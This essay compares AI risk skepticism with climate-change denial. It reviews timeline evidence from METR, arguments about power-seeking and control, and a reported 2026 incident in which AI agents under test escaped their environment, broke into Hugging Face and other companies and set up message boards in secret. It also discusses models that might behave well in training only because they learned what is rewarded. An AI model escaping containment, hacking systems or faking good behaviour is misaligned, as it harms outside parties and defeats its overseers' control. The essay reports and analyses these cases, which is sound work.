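Bender objects to the question itself, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People have used the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text. Giving these separate systems, built for separate purposes, one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She also distinguishes three things researchers mean by generality: a system may work on data it has not seen before, one type of algorithm may suit many kinds of training data, or a machine may learn as flexibly as a person does. She says researchers have, without support, offered the size of a dataset or the number of tasks in a test as evidence of the third.

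Her warning about tests is good. The claim about separate systems fits a protein-folding program and a chess engine but fits current language models poorly, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and work on a proof. And a vague word doesn't limit what engineers can build. Bender herself advises giving a working definition for the purpose at hand. The definition of AGI doesn't settle every borderline case, but researchers can test a model on one task after another without settling what intelligence is.

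### "Not soon"

In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's conclusion, which expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was equally skeptical of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control. The passage combines a claim about capability with one about danger and gives neither a date nor a reason, although people cite it as a "not soon" judgment. It is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009 but hard to score as a forecast.

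The claim that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would stall is easier to check. In the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that networks are good at matching patterns near their training data but unreliable on unusual cases. He thought making them bigger helped them predict the next word but didn't give them understanding. He therefore expected progress to falter unless researchers combined networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit symbols as algebra and computer programs do.

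A related argument is that nobody can point to a path from current systems to AGI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects several versions. The writer Erik Larson, for example, holds that AGI needs abductive inference (a leap to the best explanation) and that nobody knows how to program it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy grant that the premise may be true, but reply that safety research may take even longer than AGI, so a long wait for AGI is no reason to delay the research. This is a fair reply to someone who uses "not soon" to dismiss precautions, though it does not show that AGI is close.

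The best-known evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model on the same tasks six times. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

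p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, it grows about elevenfold at the slower rate and between 64-fold and 256-fold at the faster rate.

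Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

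The trend refutes the forecast of a stall, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria a computer can check, and its human testers lack the background an employee would have. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. So the horizon averages over quite uneven abilities. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

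The top of the scale is also the least certain part. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth on the graph may reflect this easier stretch, but growth beyond half an hour is harder to explain that way.

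METR has since tried to measure work that computers can't grade. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers tasks relevant to automating AI research, including designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment still lags behind coding, but it is improving: METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

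The gap on everyday work may be larger. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared an extension of METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, the extension put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. Part of the difference came from comparing different models, and matching them reduced the ratio to 33. Naam also addresses critics' objection that some tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks that employees set were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% at any length. Even so, anyone who reads METR's graph as a countdown to AGI has to explain a ratio as large as 33.

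On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified all of it, the journalist Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

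This proof makes it very hard to argue that systems based on deep learning only recombine what people already know, or that they stall well short of original work. Marcus could fairly answer that Lean is a symbolic system of the kind he wanted researchers to add. That would support his view of which ingredients AI needed, but not his forecast that progress was about to falter. The proof also makes the limit Lucas and Penrose described look unimportant in practice. It does not refute them, because Gödel's theorem allows machines to find proofs within a formal system.

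The proof's implications for generality are less clear. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the human mathematician. This sets the bar too high. AGI only has to match people, and no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, alone or with help, in more than 160 years, so needing guidance on it is weak evidence that a system falls short of human ability. But the proof is also weak evidence of breadth, because few jobs offer the kind of feedback Lean does. Lean checks each step immediately, so a system can try enormous numbers of steps and keep the ones that work.

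Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, draws the line in almost the same place but finds it alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. It is unclear how much of AI research can be definitely tested, but METR's results on designing tests suggest that not all of it can be yet. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step forward on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

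De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not provide. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but a system that finds correct answers is just as capable when nobody understands them, and it is probably harder to supervise.

The "no path" claim has become hard to defend for work that a computer can check. People can still reasonably expect AGI to take longer than the graphs suggest when the work depends on judgment or years of context.

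### "Not dangerous"

The oldest argument for this position is Samuel's, that a machine has no will of its own. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have both argued a modern version, that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not determine what those goals are. On this view, people want to dominate one another because natural selection favored ancestors who did. Engineers have no reason to design that wish into AI, so a highly intelligent machine could be content to serve.

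Most people who fear AI accept the first two steps. They dispute the last, because a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off, so a system that plans well might pursue all three as means to its goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Its weak point is the assumption that AI will have goals that reach far beyond the task at hand. A system that answers a question and stops has little use for power. But companies are now building agents to carry out long projects with little supervision, which makes the assumption more plausible than it was for a chess program. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats this assumption as one of several separate premises. The others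 are that training will tend to produce goals its designers did not choose, that many such goals would be disastrous, and that systems with bad goals could take control of the future from people.

Yampolskiy adds that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. No argument about what engineers would normally want protects against that person.

Other optimists expect AI to go wrong but think people will fix the problems as they arise. Aircraft became safe through decades of accidents, investigations and redesigns, and nobody could have written the safety rules before anyone had flown. The AI researcher Michael Littman compared designing protections against AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more careful version of the argument. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically,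 and developers to learn from the small failures, so he put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote both researchers and reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case.

Learning from failure requires failures that people can notice and survive. This objection is stronger than "prepare for the worst," which on its own could apply to any technology. Learning from failure breaks down if a system behaves well in testing but differently afterward, or if developers fix the visible symptom but not the cause. The feedback argument therefore depends on how AI fails. The agent incidents of 2026 are some of the first real evidence on that question, and optimists and pessimists interpret them differently. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Claire Lehmann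 (2026) interviews one of the optimists, who discusses what the incidents did and did not show and thinks the real risks lie elsewhere.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, offer the most developed case that there is enough time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a system can do harm only through the powers people give it, and that organizations hand over power slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, regulation and liability slow adoption further. That leaves time to find failures and build controls such as monitoring, audits, limits on access and automatic shutoffs. Most of these controls act on the system's surroundings, so they do not depend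 on the model having good goals.

The AI Futures Project wrote the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument at almost every step. It opposes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict "speed limits" to AI progress and that control without alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is enough. The paper's most damaging point is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research first, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. If AI speeds up that research, much stronger systems could exist before the rest of the economy has adapted to the current ones.

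Some evidence suggests that this has begun. According to Dan Williams's account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's own researchers also thought that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a doubling is far from an explosion. But the acceleration shows that slow adoption by hospitals does not imply slow adoption by laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on both being slow.

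Language models offer another reason for optimism. Earlier theorists often imagined a machine that would pursue a badly worded goal literally, like a genie, because nobody could write human values down as a formula. Language models seem to have made that problem much smaller, since they learn ordinary human concepts from text and usually interpret a request as the speaker meant it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers also have advantages no parent or employer has, because they can read and alter every number inside a model, test it as often as they like and adjust it directly toward the behavior they want.

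This is evidence against one older worry, but weaker evidence against the fear that a model will understand what people want without caring about it. Yudkowsky and others say the second was their concern all along, since a superintelligent machine would obviously understand its makers. A model with good goals would behave well during training, but so would one that had learned what its trainers reward. Researchers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do, and methods that work on a model weaker than its makers may fail on a stronger one. These points don't show that current models have bad goals, only that their good behavior is weaker evidence of good goals than it appears.

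The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that both sides spend too much effort on whether machines will rebel. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would provide and how easily it would let people create dangerous technologies. Many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, even a perfectly steerable AI could be catastrophic, because it would follow the instructions of someone who wanted to build a weapon. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but that protects people only while the developers control it.

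### Disputing speed and scale

Many skeptics no longer fit neatly under any of the three labels. Dan Williams describes and largely shares a view he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They do not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning will hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities rest on something a machine could never reproduce. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among these skeptics.

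Responsible skeptics doubt what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective. On that view, AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superhuman systems will follow quickly, and those systems will transform the world soon afterward. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. The skeptics mostly accept the direction, but they expect the feedback from AI research to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society to be more gradual.

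One of his reasons is that the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history, and predictions like that are usually wrong. This is a sensible starting point, but how much it matters depends on the evidence that follows. Suppose someone begins with a 2% chance that the perspective is right, and then sees evidence ten times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. The chance rises to about 17%, which is still low but far too high to ignore.

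The starting figure is disputable. Someone who compares AI with electricity will choose a lower figure than someone who compares it with the arrival of farming or industry. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that most disputes over whether AGI would transform society likewise reflect beliefs about the history of technology more than facts about the systems.

They are probably right about the starting points, but some of the dispute over speed does turn on measurable facts. After METR's report on Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two conclusions that people tended to run together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, which he now thinks considerably more likely. The other is that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, on which he moved only moderately. The second conclusion depends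 on a loop with three links:

- Better models must supply much more research labor.
- The extra labor must produce more research even when the supply of computing power stays fixed.
- The extra research must produce better models.

Davidson found the first link much stronger than he had thought. The second link is the crux, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could hold them back however many AI assistants they had. He writes that a twofold speedup without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but the shortage could still come later. A responsible skeptic could accept everything METR reported and still expect the loop to weaken at the second link. To make that forecast checkable, the skeptic would have to say roughly how much faster research can get before computing power holds it back.

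Williams does not think his skepticism justifies complacency. He knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, and says the chance that it is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Someone who agrees with him doubts the timetable but not necessarily the danger, so may not be an AI risk skeptic. Someone who gives the same reasons for a slower pace and concludes that catastrophe is unlikely is an AI risk skeptic, and needs a further argument that people will use the extra time well.

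## Where the climate and AI sequences match and where they differ

Most of the people who compared AI skeptics with climate skeptics worry about AI. Several only sorted objections into types. One set the two sequences side by side, and that comparison is weakest on the difference between what AI can do and what harm it might cause.

### Who drew the comparison

Yampolskiy borrowed most directly from the climate debate, adapting his definition of "AI risk denial" from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He defines it as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. Wikipedia's definition also included doubt about how far people cause climate change, which has no equivalent in Yampolskiy's, presumably because everyone agrees that people build AI.

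He also reserves "pure denialism" for denying risk from existing systems. He calls doubt about future superintelligent systems skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. This is a large concession, since most of the objections he collects are about superintelligence. He doesn't hold to it consistently, because later in the same paper he calls the legitimacy of risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable".

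Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted objections by how people respond to the problem. Yampolskiy quotes the passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Some people deny that the problem is real. Others deflect, accepting the problem but saying that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. A third group proposes an instant fix, and Russell thought that some of these fixes came close, perhaps by accident, to identifying the real problem. He was describing what technical audiences say when they first hear about AI risk, and he did not claim that anyone passes from one objection to the next.

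In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2025) describes three "graduated forms" of denialism in the American press. His title invites comparison with climate denial, though he does not mention climate. One form holds that AI is incompetent, another that it is a "stochastic parrot", which strings likely words together without understanding them, and the last that it will not matter much to the economy. Mounk's case against the last form is odd because he grants the facts behind it. He writes that the disruption of office work is "so far conspicuous by its absence" and explains that hospitals and other complicated organizations adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same observation when they argue that AI is a normal technology.

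The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the full comparison in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (June 2026). He argues that the left now treats AI as the right once treated climate change, and lists the fallback positions for each.

| Climate skeptics, according to Bregman | AI skeptics, according to Bregman |
|---|---|
| The climate isn't warming | It's autocomplete, a stochastic parrot |
| It's warming, but not because of us | It can mimic, but it will never reason |
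| It's us, but it won't be that bad | It passes tests, but no serious business uses it |
| It's bad, but it's China's fault and we can't afford to fix it | Businesses use it, but it's all a bubble |
| | The revenue is real, but... |

The left column ends with harm and what to do about it, but all five entries in the right column are about what AI can do or whether it makes money. A skeptic could give up all five claims without taking a position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

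Bregman's evidence has the same slant. He cites Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, as evidence against a bubble. He also reexamines a widely quoted MIT finding that 95% of corporate AI projects fail. That figure counted the 80% of companies that had never tried one as failures. If 20 companies in 100 tried and 5 succeeded, the success rate among those that tried was 25%. The correction is good, but it concerns AI's commercial success rather than its danger.

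Bregman also doesn't show anyone moving down the list. He names the linguist Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for the early entries, but nobody who went on to the later ones, so the sequence may only reflect a change in who was speaking. Bender and Gebru are also awkward examples of people who deny danger. Their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned of bias, environmental costs and misleading text, though not of machines taking over.

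### Pairing the stages

"Not dangerous" is the best match. Like impact skeptics, people who hold this view accept the development and dispute the harm. "Impossible" is a poor match for trend skepticism, because trend skeptics dispute measurements of something that has already happened, whereas people who call AGI impossible make a claim about what can ever happen. The AI counterpart of a trend skeptic is someone who denies that AI is improving, which is roughly Mounk's first form. METR's time horizons are the equivalent of the temperature record, with the calibration problems already described.

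"Not soon" comes second in the AI sequence, as attribution skepticism does in the climate sequence, but the two have nothing else in common. Attribution skeptics name a cause for an observed change, while people who say "not soon" predict when something will happen. If the sun were warming the planet, cutting emissions would not be the remedy, but if AGI is fifty years away, the case for precautions is only postponed. The climate position closest to "not soon" is the lukewarmers' claim that warming will be slow.

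Response skepticism has counterparts on both sides of the AI debate. Russell's deflectors are one, and Yampolskiy adds the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe. Someone who thinks emission cuts are futile will usually let emissions continue, but an AI safety skeptic could conclude that nobody should build AI that can't be made safe. Russell's instant fixes aren't response skepticism, because their proponents think the remedy is easy and will work.

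Bregman opposes a moratorium because, he argues, data centers stopped in California would be built in Texas or, failing that, in Abu Dhabi, handing the future to autocracies. This argument has the same form as the "China's fault" fallback he mocks in climate skeptics, that restraint at home is pointless because others will carry on. It may still be correct, and Bregman is not using it to excuse inaction, since he also supports treaties and public testing of AI models. But if the argument deserves a hearing about AI, it deserved one about emissions too. He also calls the wish to stop AI "the left's version of climate denial", although many people want to stop AI because they think it is dangerous.

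### Crediting abilities to memory

Real attribution skeptics about AI would accept something people have observed but trace it to a less worrying cause. Supporters of the parrot argument do this when they grant that a model gives good answers but say it reproduces them from its training text.

The claim that AI models succeed by memorizing makes testable predictions, as does the claim that the sun is warming the planet. If memory explains a model's success, its accuracy should fall when researchers alter a familiar problem or pose one written after the training data ended. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, pointed out in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024) that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Gary Marcus once used to show the failures of older models. Marcus replied that companies train on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models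 still fail on slight variations. His objection to Newton's evidence was fair, because a model can answer a published question from memory.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much better test. It may draw heavily on remembered techniques, as human mathematicians do, but no training text contained the answer.

Settling the cause also matters less for AI than for climate. As Mounk observes, if chatbots do in a moment what took skilled people weeks, the world will change however they do it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the same point in 2021 by citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether computers can think with asking whether submarines can swim. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander added that you could prove that submarines don't truly swim and the submarine could "just nuke you anyway". The memory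 argument is useful as a forecast that models will fail on unfamiliar problems. To the extent that they succeed, the forecast is wrong and the remaining dispute is about terminology.

Arguments about misuse come closer to climate attribution. Bregman reports that some skeptics answer warnings about biological weapons by saying that anyone can already find the information on Google. They accept that a chatbot may give dangerous advice but say that it adds nothing. Climate scientists address a similar question when they compare observed warming with what would have happened without human activity. Bregman replies to the skeptics with a study in which ChatGPT outscored 94% of PhD virologists on laboratory questions in their own field. The result makes their claim harder to believe, but a test score does not measure what the chatbot adds. Measuring that would require comparing similar people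 doing similar tasks, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine.

### Crediting misbehavior to people

The clearest attribution dispute about AI began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, describes what followed. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, a code repository, though it called their actions at RubyGems "benign". A 91-page report by METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, described some 1,200 agents that coordinated the Hugging Face break-in and left tens of thousands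 of messages about it. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with earlier hacks this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Other writers accept that the break-in happened and say that people caused it. Six researchers, mostly computer scientists and philosophers, give the fullest version of this argument in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They hold OpenAI fully responsible, saying that the company trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision. By their account, the models then did what persistent systems do when given seemingly impossible tasks. They call this reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the system's designers did not intend, and note that even robot vacuum cleaners do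 it.

The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), writing that the agents were not properly restricted and coordinated as their instructions required. Hattiangadi and colleagues concede that OpenAI did not explicitly instruct the models to behave as they did. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI told the agents to work together but not to break into anything. However, Futrelle says that the agents built their message boards illicitly, which is hard to reconcile with Higgins's claim that they were following instructions.

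The human-cause reading has supporters on both the right and the left, which complicates Bregman's view of AI denial as a problem of the left. In September, Bolt (2026) attributed the incident to human error in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*, published on the conservative site Townhall. The left-leaning podcast Tech Won't Save Us was still making a similar case on November 26, when the notes to *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026) blamed poor systems management.

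These arguments reverse the climate pattern. Climate attribution skeptics say that people are not the cause and conclude that regulation is unnecessary. In the AI dispute, the reassuring answer is that people are the cause, and many who give it want the companies held to account. Higgins quotes the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, on the worry that people who build and deploy these systems will blame "a system from nowhere". That worry is a reason for stricter rules.

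Deciding who should answer for a break-in also doesn't settle whether a stronger model would do it again. Suppose a break-in happens only when a company combines a very persistent model with weak safeguards. Either better safeguards or a less persistent model would have prevented it. Each factor is then responsible for the whole event, so it makes no sense to ask which caused most of it. Climate scientists, by contrast, can divide up the warming because the contributions from greenhouse gases and the sun, measured in watts per square meter, roughly add. A commentator who shows that OpenAI was careless has found one necessary cause without ruling out the other.

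Blaming carelessness is also reassuring only if such carelessness is rare. Three companies reported such incidents within a few weeks, so one firm's unusual instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though the firms may share testing habits and training methods. Researchers could learn more by rerunning the tests with different instructions, safeguards and models to see when the behavior stops. In this respect, attribution should be easier for AI than for climate, because climate researchers cannot rerun the twentieth century without coal to compare the results.

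Higgins points out that METR's report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company investigated it, and he advises readers to treat its conclusions with some skepticism. This lack of access also weakens his own explanation, that poor restrictions were the cause, because the investigation did not assess the restrictions.

Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as founding a series of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a rebuttal by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects to the humanlike language but accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and wants much better testing and containment. The Associated Press has likewise told journalists that AI systems "do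 not think, feel, want, or understand".

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) supports that advice with a story about the columnist's young relative, who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password had worked on an earlier vacation. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, says that the child had good pattern recognition and plenty of motivation, and that nobody would call this escaping containment or attaining superintelligence. She is right, but the child did get past the password without being told to. The story is a good argument against grand language, but it does little to dispel worries about what a more capable system might do with the same qualities.

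### A measured trend and a forecast

Climate scientists can measure warming with thermometers, but people who predict an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes from which to calculate its probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they are personal judgments and not measured frequencies. That is a reason to treat any particular estimate as uncertain, including a skeptic's estimate of 0.01%, which is also a personal judgment.

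Bregman says that METR's graph scares him more than the carbon dioxide curve in Al Gore's film. By his figures, the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, a factor of 1,440. The carbon dioxide curve is frightening because physics connects it to harm. Lindzen and Rahmstorf disagreed about how much warming a doubling of the concentration would cause, but both were estimating the same physical quantity. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much danger a doubling of the time horizon adds, so optimists and pessimists can agree on every point of METR's graph and still differ a hundredfold about the risk.

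A reader, Eugene Norman, raised a version of this problem with Alexander in 2021. Alexander had mocked the idea that AI's present harms are a reason to ignore its future ones, comparing it to saying that wildfires today make it foolish to worry about famine in 2100. Norman replied that the analogy fails because future climate change is more of what is already happening, whereas narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered that learning systems were steadily becoming more general. One program had mastered Go and then chess, and newer ones could write essays and make pictures. He admitted that this did not meet "trial-by-jury standards of evidence" and that his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was little better than a coin toss adjusted by guesswork.

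Alexander has so far been closer to right than Norman about capability, because language models have continued to become more general since then. Norman's objection still applies to danger. It is unclear whether an AI takeover would be a larger version of the Hugging Face break-in, as Cotra's "50% of the way" implies, or a different kind of event requiring abilities and goals the agents did not have.

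DYoshida, another of Alexander's readers, made the charge of retreat against enthusiasts instead. He described them as saying that AGI is near and very dangerous, then, when challenged, falling back on saying that even a small chance of disaster is worth studying. Alexander thought that this might come from different people speaking at different times, a defense that AI skeptics could also offer to Bregman. He also cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one occurred. Together, these imply about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI, which could be called both unlikely and terrifying. A person who had roughly that figure in mind from the start could therefore make both claims without retreating.

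Those who warn about AI can reasonably answer the demand for data by pointing out that climate scientists also gave their warnings before the data were clear. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 5 or 6°C. In 1979 a panel under the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C, when the temperature record still showed no clear human influence. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. A skeptic who insisted in 1979 on seeing the trend first would have been right that the record did not yet show it, but wrong about the warming that followed.

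The reply shows that a forecast can be sound without a trend to confirm it, but not that the AI forecast is sound. Charney's panel had laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and two decades of readings showing that its concentration was rising. The argument that capable AI systems will tend to seek power gives a direction but no quantity that an opponent could recalculate. The comparison also has a selection problem, since people remember the early warnings that came true. Mounk cites Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population fitted all of history until he wrote and failed afterward. Mounk uses the example against economists who expect new jobs to replace the old ones, but it is also an example of a failed warning, because Malthus predicted misery.

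Yampolskiy points to a difference in speed that supports those who worry about AI. He compares climate change to a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes superintelligent over years, and a fast takeoff to 100 degrees of warming in a week. If a fast takeoff is possible, waiting for clear data is far more dangerous than it was with climate, where three decades of delay were harmful but survivable. This makes being wrong more serious, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff more likely.

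### Whose consensus

Experts agree far more about climate change than about AI risk, which matters if denial is defined as contradicting a consensus. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that the planet is warming and that people are the main cause, and outsiders such as the Berkeley Earth team have checked the temperature record. Prominent AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic at all. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio warn of disaster while LeCun dismisses the idea.

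Yampolskiy finds his consensus in "the AI Safety community", citing open letters with thousands of signatures and new research centers. But people who think the risk is negligible seldom go into AI safety, so agreement inside the field is weak evidence. He is also inconsistent about whether agreement matters. When the computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin wrote that most leading AI researchers thought a runaway superintelligence very improbable, Yampolskiy answered that they had misrepresented those researchers' views, and that scientific facts "are not determined by democratic process" in any case. The first answer may be correct, but the second would undermine his own definition of denial, which relies on consensus.

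### Accepting one danger and rejecting the other

Dubhashi is also one of the six researchers who blamed OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in. Their article, published by Tech Policy Press on November 4, 2026, counts directly against the idea that climate denial and AI risk skepticism come from the same habit of mind. Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk. They cite a United Nations projection that warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century, and say that even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe requires cutting emissions by 18% before 2030. On AGI, they write that any rational estimate of p(doom), the probability of an AI apocalypse, should be "minuscule".

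The article connects AI to climate change through the energy that data centers use. AI is on course to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, and fossil fuels will probably supply most of the increase. The race to build AGI is therefore dangerous even if nobody ever builds it. This argument doesn't depend on anything else in the article, and someone terrified of superintelligence could accept all of it.

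Their case against AGI danger is weaker. They are answering a paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will soon follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall on hardware, data or some scientific idea that nobody has had yet, and that nobody can give a precise route to AGI. From this they conclude, reasonably, that an imminent AGI is "highly uncertain". Then they conclude that the danger is vanishingly small, which does not follow. Leaving aside disasters that don't involve AGI, the estimate is a product:

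chance of catastrophe = chance of AGI × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

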